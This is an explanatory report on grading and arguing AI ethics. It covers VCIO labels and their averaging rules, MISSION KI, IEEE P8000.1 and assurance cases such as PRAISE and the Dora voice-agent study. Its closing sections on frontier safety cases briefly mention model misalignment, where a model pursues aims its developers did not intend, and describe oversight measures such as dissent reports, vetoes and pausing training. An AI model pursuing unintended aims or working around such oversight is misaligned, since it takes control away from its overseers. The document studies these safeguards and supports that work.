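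The third indicator covers who can see the list of data attributes the software used, such as "years of experience" or "postcode". The firm gets an A if it shows the list to everyone. It gets a B if it shows the list only to employers, authorities and outside reviewers such as researchers and courts, and it may require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It gets a C if only employers and authorities can see the list.

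Hauschke and Hildebrandt handle trade secrets more practically than IEEE does. A firm can get an A for its system and datasets while keeping both confidential, as long as regulators, watchdogs, researchers or courts can examine them and the non-disclosure agreement doesn't stop those people from publishing their conclusions. An assessor can check this by asking for the name of a researcher who had access and phoning them, which is easier than judging whether a firm means what its policy document says.

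None of the catalogue's 12 transparency indicators covers whether anyone tells applicants that software will rank them. One privacy indicator covers notices that an organisation is collecting data, but an applicant who sends in a CV already knows that. IEEE devotes a whole driver to people's awareness that they are dealing with an AI system. Both groups of experts started from transparency but disagreed about whether to include this disclosure, as one would expect from the AI Ethics Impact Group's claim about deduction.

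### Letters for documents, letters for results

Most of the observables describe documents, procedures or access. Only one of the 53 indicators has numerical thresholds, and it concerns renewable energy in the data centres used for development. Its grades run from A or B for at least 99% renewable energy to G for less than 20%.

The indicators on fairness during development have no such thresholds. One indicator covers whether the firm has metrics to track fairness, such as the rate at which its software wrongly rejects members of different groups. To get an A, the firm must have several metrics that fit its definition of fairness, develop them with the groups concerned, and document them publicly. It could keep the A even if those metrics repeatedly showed a large gap between men and women.

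This is partly defensible, since the right threshold depends on the job and on how fairness is defined. But it leaves the catalogue weighted towards process requirements, an imbalance the 2020 group had warned about.

The structure doesn't require this. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, uses VCIO's four-level design but fills the bottom level with measurements from tests and simulations, such as whether a system detected a specific vehicle. The ranking firm's assessor could similarly submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and base the grade on how many pairs receive different ranks, though someone would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

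### From 53 letters to five

To combine the grades, an assessor first turns each letter into a penalty score:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Most indicators are ordinary "score indicators", but the rule also allows for two kinds of anchor. A negative anchor is a necessary condition for the criterion, and a positive anchor is a sufficient one. For each criterion, the assessor proceeds as follows:

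1. If a negative anchor has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation stops. A negative anchor graded F or better counts as an ordinary score.
2. If a positive anchor has an A, the criterion gets an A. A positive anchor with any lower grade counts as an ordinary score.
3. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores, divides by the number of indicators, rounds the result and turns it back into a letter.

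The negative anchor comes first, so a failed necessary condition overrides a fulfilled sufficient one. The assessor then averages the criteria grades and rounds the result in the same way to get a letter for the value, but without anchors.

A few cases show what the rule does:

| Grades | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, rounded to 1 | B |
| Five As and a G, no anchors | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 | B |
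| Five As and a G, with the G on a negative anchor | Stops at step 1 | G |
| Five Gs and an A, with the A on a positive anchor and no negative anchor | Stops at step 2 | A |
| Three criteria graded B, A and D | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 | B or C |

The last result depends on how the assessor rounds the average. Hauschke and Hildebrandt describe a "rounded average", which suggests rounding to the nearest whole number and would give a B. They also write that the assessor rounds to "the next integer", which could mean rounding up and would give a C. Their worked example, the first row of the table, doesn't show which they mean, because 0.5 becomes 1 on either reading.

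The choice of rounding rule matters most for the top grade. The first criterion for reliability has eight indicators, each scored from 0 for an A to 3 for a D. A product with seven As and one D averages 0.375. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives it an A despite the D, while rounding up gives it a B. If assessors round up, a product gets an A only when all eight indicators are As.

Assessors can also leave out indicators that don't apply. The catalogue marks some as skippable, including all five on human oversight, because each fits only one way of dividing decisions between people and software. The assessor then averages only the remaining indicators. This is reasonable, but skipping a bad answer improves the average, so a firm has an incentive to argue that the indicators it does worst on don't apply.

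### A firm that tells applicants nothing and gets a B

The ranking firm can now be graded on transparency as a whole. Suppose it documents its data and system very well and gives employers and authorities access to everything under non-disclosure agreements. It publishes its reasons for choosing a simple model. Its software explains each rank to recruiters through an interface that the firm tested with them, but the firm offers applicants no explanation.

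| Criterion | Indicator grades | Average | Criterion grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of datasets | A, A | 0 | A |
| Documentation of operation | A, A | 0 | A |
| Intelligibility | A, B, B, G | 2 | C |
| Accessibility | B, B, C, C | 1.5 | C |

The four criteria score 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average 1, so the firm gets a B for transparency whichever way the assessor rounds. An applicant who saw that B beside an employer's job advertisement would learn nothing about their ranking, although they could reasonably expect to.

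The firm gets its B through compensation. Negative anchors are meant to prevent this, but the published catalogue's tables don't mark any indicator as one. The only anchor they label is a positive one, which gives an A for data protection to a dataset that demonstrably contains no personal data.

An anchor would have only a limited effect. If explanations for applicants were a negative anchor, the firm's G there would lower its whole intelligibility criterion to a G. But the four criteria would then score 0, 0, 6 and 2, which average 2, so the firm would still get a C for transparency.

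High grades can also compensate for low grades on quite different subjects. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A firm with a G on every indicator of fairness during development, and As everywhere else, would get a C for fairness. Its good ecological grades would probably not matter to an applicant whom the software marked down for her sex.

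Privacy has a similar problem. Its first criterion has a single indicator, whether the organisation complies with the EU's data protection law, with an A for yes and a G for no. A firm that broke the law but did well on the other two criteria would get a C for privacy. It's hard to see why breaking the law isn't a negative anchor.

### Indicators that nobody can trade off

The 2020 group had rejected averaging. It compared two familiar ways of combining results. A school averages a pupil's marks, so a B in one mathematics test can make up for a D in another. Authorities rate water differently: a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. (This assumes that the residents have already won the argument about what the lake is for.)

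The group recommended the water method for AI because it regarded indicators as necessary conditions, which cannot replace each other. Its example is a developer who checks a system for bias but does nothing about the bias found, which by the group's reasoning has the same effect as not checking. Averaging an A for checking and a G for acting would still give that developer a D.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't explain why they switched to averaging, even though Hauschke was in the 2020 group and Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE worked on both projects. One possible reason, found in the 2020 report, is that under minimum requirements a firm stuck at a B because of one hard indicator can't raise its grade by improving the others. The group suggested adding a "+" to the grade for extra effort, but an average rewards at least some of that effort automatically. A footnote in the same report also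 allows that results on different indicators might sometimes compensate for each other, but the report doesn't explain how that fits with treating every indicator as necessary.

The simplest version of the water method takes the lowest grade. The group wanted stakeholders to negotiate which answer each overall grade requires on each indicator, so that a B for transparency might require an A for documentation but only a C for access. A third approach keeps the average but gives important indicators more weight. The table compares the three approaches for a criterion with six indicators, where the weighted version counts the first indicator five times.

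| Grades | Average | Lowest grade | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Bs | B | B | B |
| A G on the first indicator, As on the rest | B | G | D |
| Six Gs | G | G | G |

The average cannot distinguish a product that is good all round from an excellent one with a complete failure. Using the lowest grade treats a product with one failure the same as one that fails everywhere, and a single harsh or mistaken assessor can give a good product a bad overall grade. Weighting falls between the two. If the first indicator has weight *w* and the others have a weight of 1, the second row has an average of 6*w* ÷ (5 + *w*). For one failure to produce an overall G, the first indicator would need at least 55 times the weight of each of the others, or more than 25 times if the assessor rounds up, so weights are a poor way to create a veto.

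The 2022 rule implicitly gives indicators different weights. Hauschke and Hildebrandt weight the criteria equally because they consider them equally significant, but the criteria contain different numbers of indicators. Each of the two indicators on datasets makes up an eighth of the transparency grade, while explanations for applicants make up a sixteenth. The single question about data protection law makes up a third of the privacy grade. Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't argue that a datasheet matters twice as much as an explanation, so these weights seem to be a by-product of how they grouped the questions.

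Averaging also treats the letters as equally spaced, so a fall from F to G lowers the average as much as a fall from A to B. If the penalty for a G were 12 points instead of 6, five As and a G would average to a C. Someone has to choose the size of the gaps, because the order of the letters doesn't determine it.

The 2022 rule does require the lowest grade when a system contains several models or datasets that deserve different grades on an indicator, so the ranking firm cannot offset an undocumented dataset with a well-documented one. The same logic would seem to apply when a recruiter gets an excellent explanation and an applicant gets none.

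The best rule is probably to average most indicators but treat a few as vetoes, which would have to apply to the grade for the value as well as the grade for the criterion. Choosing the vetoes is the hard part, because the model's designers must state which failures they consider unacceptable however well an organisation scores elsewhere.

### A label without a pass mark

The AI Ethics Impact Group designed its label to describe a product regardless of how it is used. Software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend would carry the same letter grades in a parole hearing as in planning support after release. A separate risk matrix sorts uses into five classes by how much harm the system could do and how much the affected people depend on its decision. Uses in the lowest class require no consideration of AI ethics, while algorithmic decision-making systems should not be used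 in the highest class. Regulators could demand minimum grades for the classes in between.

*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticises the resulting label because it has no prerequisites and merely describes compliance. That is accurate, as VDE SPEC 90012 explicitly sets no minimum requirements. This is deliberate. An energy label likewise leaves a shop free to sell inefficient refrigerators. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on somebody else to set a minimum. Until a regulator or an employer does so, a product with a G in every row could legitimately carry the label.

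The same paper says it is unclear how the 2020 report defined or arrived at its values. This is only partly fair, since the report discusses each value at some length. But it gives little reason for choosing these six beyond current debate and practicality.

A related and more serious problem is who took part in the deliberation. If no level follows from the one above, the choice of participants matters greatly, and the 2020 group called for extensive negotiation with all stakeholders before anyone issued a label. The experts listed for VDE SPEC 90012 came from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, from universities and research institutes, from the testing company TÜV Süd and from the think tank iRights.Lab. The list includes no consumer association or trade union. VDE published no draft for comment, and its procedure for such documents doesn't require every interested group to take part.

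### Fixed questions or questions that fit

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (who was also in the 2020 group) revise the model more thoroughly in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). They find VCIO workable but think it lacks a step, because values describe desirable states without specifying how to act. They therefore insert principles, which guide action, between values and criteria and call the result VPCIO. Transparency, privacy, accountability and reliability become principles under the values of well-being, justice and understanding.

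They developed their version for an AI-assisted robot that surveys radiological hazards, then tried it on face-swapping software for images. For the robot, they kept many of VDE's criteria and added others, including, under transparency, a criterion on uncertainty in what the robot detects. They conclude that an indicator system needs adapting to each context.

Adapting the questions to each product seems right, but it makes labels harder to compare, because two products rated B may have been assessed on different questions. If every product is assessed on the same questions, some questions will be irrelevant and others will be missing, such as whether job applicants are told about the software. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed set of core questions for every product, plus published additions for each type of use. A label for hiring software could then also cover what applicants know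 and how often their challenges succeed.

### The Joint Specification and MISSION KI

In November 2024, VDE, IEEE, Positive AI and the French research institute IRT SystemX issued Joint Specification V1.0, which draws on IEEE's CertifAIEd, VDE SPEC 90012 and Positive AI's framework. In its announcement, IEEE contrasts the specification's graded results with traditional pass-or-fail assessments and lists six principles to grade: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. Accountability isn't among them, although both IEEE and VDE had treated it as a main heading.

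The partners intended the specification as the basis for a European "AI Trust" label and passed it to IEEE to develop into a standard. An IEEE director said that MISSION KI, a German government initiative, had used it in developing a quality standard for AI.

MISSION KI ran from May 2023 to December 2025. According to eco's *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), an interview with its deputy project manager, the initiative had €32 million in federal funding, which also paid for work on data sharing and support for start-ups. It showed a first version of the quality standard in October 2024. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the finished version, with an online testing portal, on 26 November 2025. VDE had developed it with PwC Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and two organisations that specialise in testing AI.

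The standard is voluntary and covers only systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act. A firm that sells film recommendation software could use it, but the ranking firm could not, because the Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk.

*MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, sets out the procedure. The provider first describes what the system is for and how it works, then analyses how much protection each requirement needs in that setting, usually rating the need as high, moderate or low. Reliability matters in every setting, but other requirements vary. For software that distributes electricity, for instance, discrimination matters little, but operators and authorities must be able to understand the decisions. The provider then answers a VCIO catalogue, which has VDE SPEC 90012 as one of its three main sources but uses grades from A to D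 instead of A to G. The provider supports its grades with documents and technical tests.

The result is a pass or a fail. Each criterion must reach the level set by its protection need, so a criterion with a high need requires an A. An excellent grade for documentation cannot make up for a poor one for explanations if both have high protection needs. This is much closer to the minimum requirements of 2020 than to the averages of 2022. An earlier version set the target for each whole value, which left more room for strong criteria to offset weak ones under the same value. Indicators within a criterion may still offset one another, depending on how the provider combines them.

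Linking the pass mark to the use also answers the complaint that a VCIO label has no prerequisites. But it makes the result depend heavily on the protection analysis. A provider that rates the need for transparency as low faces an easier test, and the standard relies on self-assessment, with outside validation optional. A customer should therefore read the protection analysis before the result.

The standard's assessment is a "plausibility check". A pass means that the documented measures look appropriate for the needs identified, but nobody has quantified the remaining risk. The result applies only to the version assessed. It lapses if the provider changes the system significantly, if the system's purpose changes, or if outside conditions shift, for example because new data no longer resembles the old.

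There is little evidence from practice. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, tested methods for the initiative in five fields of medicine and healthcare. It was developing criteria particularly for high-risk applications, so its pilots may have been harder cases than the finished standard covers. Pilots like these can show whether a company can complete the assessment. To find out whether people are treated better when a product has passed, someone would have to follow such products after release and compare them with similar products that were never assessed.

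VDE still offers assessments against the standard commercially, now that the funding has ended. Its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises workshops and support throughout the assessment, after which VDE and the customer document the results together. VDE knows the standard well because it helped write it, but the customer pays VDE, so a buyer shouldn't treat the report as an independent check. The OECD's entry for the standard lists no use cases so far.

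### Seven scores at IEEE

The Joint Specification's other descendant is a planned IEEE standard, P8000.1. The IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a project authorisation from September, describes a method for giving grades on key principles. IEEE reports that the working group approved the first version of its draft on 22 April 2026. In June, IEEE approved a revised authorisation, the IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* (2026), which adds criteria to the title and explicitly extends the scope to individual components as well as complete systems. The project remains active, and IEEE has not yet approved the standard.

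The method produces seven separate scores, one for each of the Joint Specification's six principles and one for accountability, which has been added back. The list now matches the European expert group's seven key requirements. IEEE intends the scores to support a rating service and a certification programme for both high-risk and other systems, so the ranking firm could eventually use them.

Keeping the scores separate is a good decision because a buyer can see that a product is strong on privacy but weak on transparency, which a single total could hide. The stated scope also includes interdependencies between the principles, which VDE's averages leave out. For example, an assessor can hardly judge whether a ranking is fair if the firm won't reveal what data went into it.

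Assessors will be able to select criteria that fit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This follows from the idea that every level needs a fresh ethical judgement, but an 8 for fairness in one country may not be comparable with an 8 in another. IEEE's public summary also doesn't explain how an assessor combines results within a principle. If the assessor takes a plain average, a hiring product could still score well for transparency even if it gives applicants no information.

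## Assurance cases: arguing that a principle is met

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers who have to show that a nuclear plant or an aircraft is safe often write one, called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. Some researchers now want AI developers to write assurance cases for ethical principles as well.

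In the VCIO example, the ranking firm earned a B for transparency by averaging, although it explained nothing to applicants. Nobody had to justify concluding from twelve grades that the firm is fairly transparent. An assurance case has to include that justification. It contains the main claim, the smaller claims that support it, the reasons those are enough, the setting in which the argument holds, and the evidence. Readers can then examine the reasoning as well as the evidence, and can reject the conclusion even if they accept all the evidence.

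### A transparency argument for the ranking firm

One common way to draw such an argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains that GSN builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", and a "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. "Context" defines terms and sets the limits of the case, and a "solution" refers to an item of evidence.

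Engineers draw these elements as shapes joined by arrows, but an indented list is enough for a small case. The ranking firm's case might look like this, with invented evidence:

- Goal 1: Applicants can find out that the software ranked them, and why, in time to challenge the result.
  - Context: Version 4 of the software, as one supermarket chain uses it to hire shop staff. "In time" means within 14 days of the decision.
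  - Strategy: Argue that an applicant needs notice, an explanation and a way to object, and that each is in place.
  - Goal 2: Applicants know before they apply that software will rank them.
    - Solution: A survey in which 180 of 200 recent applicants knew this.
  - Goal 3: Every rejected applicant who asks receives an accurate explanation.
    - Solution: Tests in which changing the factors that an explanation mentions also changed the rank.
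    - Defeater: The software sends explanations to the employer, and nobody has checked whether the employer forwards them.
  - Goal 4: Challenges reach a person who can change the result.
    - Solution: Records of last year's 60 challenges, nine of which led to a new ranking.

A defeater is a reason for doubting a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. This one casts doubt on an inference, because the tests may show that the explanations are accurate, but not that any applicant received one. A critic could also question the evidence for Goal 2, since people who answer surveys may be the sort who read notices. The strategy is open to criticism too, because an applicant who can't read the language of the explanation still won't know why they were below the cut. The context limits the case to version 4, so the firm needs to revisit it after retraining the model.

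The firm could remove the defeater by emailing explanations directly to applicants and asking a sample of them whether the emails arrived. Or it could narrow the goal and promise explanations only to employers, which would be honest, but the case would no longer cover applicants. Under VCIO's averages, an excellent datasheet could make up for the gap, but here it can't, because a datasheet doesn't support Goal 3.

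The method has weaknesses. The firm writes Goal 1 itself and could have chosen an easier goal, such as "employers have full documentation of the software". A case also doesn't produce a letter grade that an employer could use to compare two products. Porter and colleagues think that people without specialist knowledge can follow an assurance case, which is plausible for the short case above. However, Feakins and colleagues note that cases for real systems can become long because they analyse individual components as well as the whole.

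### PRAISE: three matrices and a supporting principle

A firm can start from one of the reusable templates that engineers call argument patterns. Porter and colleagues designed one for ethics called PRAISE (from "principles-based ethics assurance"). Its top goal is that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They chose "use" rather than "design" because it covers more. People can misuse a well-designed system, and a user's good intentions can't redeem an unethically built one.

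The pattern is based on the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. Porter and colleagues agree with Mittelstadt that principles alone guarantee nothing, and claim only that principles can help within a workable framework.

The people writing a PRAISE case begin with three analyses, each producing a matrix that shows how the system affects each group of people. For benefits, they identify the kind of benefit each group gets, its likelihood and its importance to that group, and plan how to monitor it while the system is in use. For harms, they do the same with the kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard, and record the risk that remains after the developer's controls.

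The autonomy analysis covers only the people closest to the system and has five conditions. The system should not deceive these people, or unduly nudge or coerce them. It should respond to features of the world that they would endorse as relevant. They should be able to consent or opt out, and somebody should be able to physically stop the system if it goes wrong.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station around an area five miles wide. Their examples would fill the matrices roughly as follows:

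| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Crashes, anxiety, loss of privacy | The car might pick up a drunken party when someone is travelling alone at night |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Collisions, cameras, worse detection of people whom the training data leaves out | The service may nudge their daily behaviour, and a regulator may have to consent for them |
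| Human taxi drivers | None named | Loss of work | None named |
| Developer and operator | Income | Legal, financial and reputational damage | Outside the analysis |

Transparency has a supporting role. It covers both the decisions people made about the system and how the system itself works. Porter and colleagues borrow their standards for the quality of this information from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. The information should be true, relevant, clearly put and in the right amount.

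Porter and colleagues consider transparency important only when and because it helps to realise the other principles. This is a substantial ethical choice, given how widely the published guidelines endorse transparency. A rejected job applicant might think the employer owes them a reason even if knowing it would change nothing. Under PRAISE, the applicant would have to present that claim as a question of autonomy or harm. PRAISE also omits responsibility, which Porter and colleagues leave to a separate argument that they expect to connect later.

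### What nobody could reasonably reject

The justice argument determines whether the system is acceptable. Porter and colleagues define it as acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Somebody will object to almost any decision, so an objection counts only if the objector has good grounds, on the assumption that everyone is looking for terms that others could accept too. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and belongs to the social contract tradition, which justifies rules by what free and equal people would agree to.

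The people writing the assurance case first look for unacceptable combinations in the matrices, an approach Porter and colleagues take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No group should bear only risk. A group that bears risk and gains very little should receive something more in return, and nobody should have their autonomy unduly limited. If the operator can't eliminate such a combination, it should not deploy the system.

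The next step is to check whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. For example, the robo-taxi might be inconvenient for disabled passengers, or make residents on low incomes travel further to find affordable transport.

What survives goes to a group of specialists and affected people, or representatives those people trust. They use reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls, moving back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it. For the robo-taxi, the city might agree to publish air quality data and reconsider the service if the air gets worse.

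The taxi drivers are the best test of the definition. Thousands of passengers gain a little from the service, while perhaps a few hundred drivers lose their livelihoods. The passengers' gains could outweigh the drivers' loss under an averaging rule, but not under PRAISE, because a group that bears only loss has good grounds to object. Somebody therefore has to offer the drivers retraining or other work. This seems right, and it is the definition's clearest advantage over a score.

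PRAISE gives much less guidance on how much to offer. A 60-year-old driver who gets a six-week course in warehouse logistics has received something, but could reasonably think it inadequate. To decide whether it is adequate, the group would have to compare the driver's burden with the burdens on others if the city refused the service, including pedestrians whom human drivers would hit. The definition identifies this comparison, but PRAISE supplies no scale for making it. Porter and colleagues acknowledge this as their main practical limitation, since nobody has yet settled how to measure non-financial benefits, psychological harm or limits on autonomy.

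The definition and the procedure can also give different results. Reflective equilibrium ends when no party has to make an unpalatable compromise, but real taxi drivers may find any plan that ends their trade unpalatable. Their refusal could then block a service that they couldn't *reasonably* reject. Porter and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, where rich and powerful parties hold out for their own advantage. They recommend strong representation for vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on course. But if that person can decide whose objection is reasonable, the result depends on their judgement as much as on any agreement.

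The assurance case also depends on who gets a row in the matrix. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include miners who dig up the minerals, workers who label the training images, and future generations. They warn that limiting the scope to keep the work manageable can become a form of "wilful myopia".

### Applying the pattern to a voice agent

The first application to a real system was to Dora, a voice agent that telephones patients for routine follow-up, most often after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the interim results. Dora was then in use at 12 National Health Service trusts in England. In one study, it flagged 94% of the patients an ophthalmologist would have flagged and cleared 86% of those the ophthalmologist would have cleared. In another, 445 of the 742 patients who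 completed a call no longer needed an appointment.

The team worked through the pattern in four workshops and found good evidence for several of the benefits to patients. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, the median score for recommending Dora was 9 out of 10. Patients who couldn't use Dora, for instance because they spoke no English, might also benefit indirectly. In one cataract service, follow-up had taken six weeks on average, and the target fell to between three and four weeks once Dora freed up staff.

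The more interesting results concerned clinicians. Dora could spare them repetitive calls, but it could also leave them with only the difficult cases and deprive trainees of practice. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so clinicians have little chance to refuse. They also have less power to intervene once Dora has its list and is calling perhaps 80 patients at once. The team worried that a clinician could become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. It noted that earlier work had examined the risks to patients, hospitals and the developer more thoroughly than the risks to clinicians.

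The workshops also produced practical suggestions. Hospitals could let patients choose a call from a person, give them a number to ring with concerns, and spell out who is responsible when a clinician follows or overrides Dora's recommendation.

An ordinary safety review could easily miss the point about clinicians, so this is some evidence that the pattern draws attention to neglected groups. But no similar team discussed Dora without the pattern for comparison. The authors ran the workshops themselves, and three of the six worked for Ufonia, which develops Dora. Patient representatives and frontline clinicians were due to join later. Their absence is a serious weakness because the method defines acceptability by what affected people could reject.

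It also affects the central finding. Kaas and colleagues found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, provided that the limits on autonomy aren't "undue", but they left open whether the limits on clinicians are undue. If frontline clinicians argued convincingly that they are, Dora would fail the test unless hospitals used it differently.

### The Turing platform and the BIG argument

Writing a case from scratch takes time and some training. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, therefore offers free, open-source software called the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform. A user states a goal for a system, such as fairness or explainability, breaks the goal into claims about the system and the project behind it, and attaches evidence to each claim. Users can also share their cases and adapt other people's patterns.

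The platform largely lets users choose the goal, whereas PRAISE prescribes most of the structure. Letting users choose makes it easier to write a case about transparency alone, but also to pick a goal that the firm already meets. Software can show that a claim has no evidence attached, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, McDermid and colleagues at York, puts ethics and safety into a single structure. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity, an integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, which includes attending to context and matching effort to risk. The paper builds on PRAISE and on York's existing methods for arguing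 that autonomous systems and their machine-learning components are safe.

Connecting the parts is useful because a technical fix can shift a burden from one group to another. If engineers make the robo-taxi safer by keeping it off streets with poor road markings, and those streets are mostly in poorer districts, the fix strengthens the safety argument but weakens the justice argument. Engineers who wrote two separate cases might never notice the conflict. The BIG argument is a proposed structure for a case, and people who follow it can still argue badly.

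### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that a person whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Traditional hazard analysis starts instead with the ways a system could hurt someone. At the ranking firm, an engineer who has to show that applicants receive explanations will collect examples of explanations, whereas an engineer who has to find applicants who received none will check what employers do with the explanations.

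The Nimrod Review illustrates the criticism with a fatal accident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for this type of aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The people who worked on the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the task largely as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

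Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". The danger is at least as great for ethics. A hidden fire hazard eventually causes a fire, which somebody will investigate, but a rejected applicant who never got an explanation will probably apply elsewhere. A bad transparency case could therefore go unnoticed for years.

There is also little evidence that the method works. Leveson complained that most authors explained how to write a safety case or gave their opinion of the idea, without testing whether it made anything safer. This is hard to test because serious accidents are rare and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things at the same time. The Dora workshops are a start for ethics cases, but they examined whether a team could use the pattern and what the team noticed, not whether patients or clinicians benefited.

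Porter and colleagues suggest that, in the longer term, PRAISE could be judged by whether people more readily welcome and adopt the systems that have gone through it. This would be a poor test because people also adopt harmful products. A better test would track what happens to the groups in the matrices.

### Writing down the doubts

Defenders of assurance cases mostly accept these criticisms and propose better cases. Haddon-Cave himself recommended shorter documents that concentrate on the main risks. In 2020, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a revision of the method called Assurance 2.0. It requires whoever writes the case to search for defeaters and record them in it. The writer must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The aim is to continue until further doubts would no longer change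 the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want people writing assurance cases to weigh evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. Many of the documents on IEEE's evidence lists are weak evidence by that test. Replies to a hundred real requests from applicants would be much stronger, because a secretive firm would struggle to produce good ones.

Explicit defeaters don't prevent confirmation bias if the author chooses them. The ranking firm could list five easy doubts, refute them all and leave out the one about employers. Somebody else therefore has to look for doubts, and do it properly. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. An assurance case at least gives a diligent outsider a precise list of steps to challenge.

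*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, suggests reviewing AI safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This objection usefully corrects the history, but it is a weak argument against asking a second team to make the opposing case.

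### How AI developers use safety cases in 2026

AI companies took up safety cases because they were concerned about catastrophic risks from their most capable, or "frontier", models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, describes a safety case as an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Clymer and colleagues listed 16 arguments that such a case could contain and rated each for practicality, strength and how well it would work for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

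Cases for real models have followed the hypothetical ones. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes writing one about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. His team identified nine ways this could cause harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why the evidence pointed to a low risk. They had earlier written detailed cases for imaginary future models, but Bowman found that a real deployment revealed practical constraints.

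Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of how developers have adapted the method. Their main complaint is that the cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas an aircraft's safety depends on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on testing. They also found a published example that gave evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but left out the argument, which is the step that distinguishes an assurance case from a checklist. Habli co-wrote this critique as well as PRAISE and the BIG argument, so it partly defends York's own approach, but both points are sound.

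OpenAI has since proposed making the argument at an earlier stage. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The guidelines call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

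Several of OpenAI's training safety guidelines address confirmation bias, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. An employee who did not write the safety case looks for holes in it and estimates the risk independently in a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause all training that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate it.

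The dissenting report is close to what Assurance 2.0 calls for, and a veto means that the majority can't override one leader's doubts. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI also intends to give auditors enough access to verify the case. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

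OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November 2026, describes the protections at each stage, from research to internal use to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

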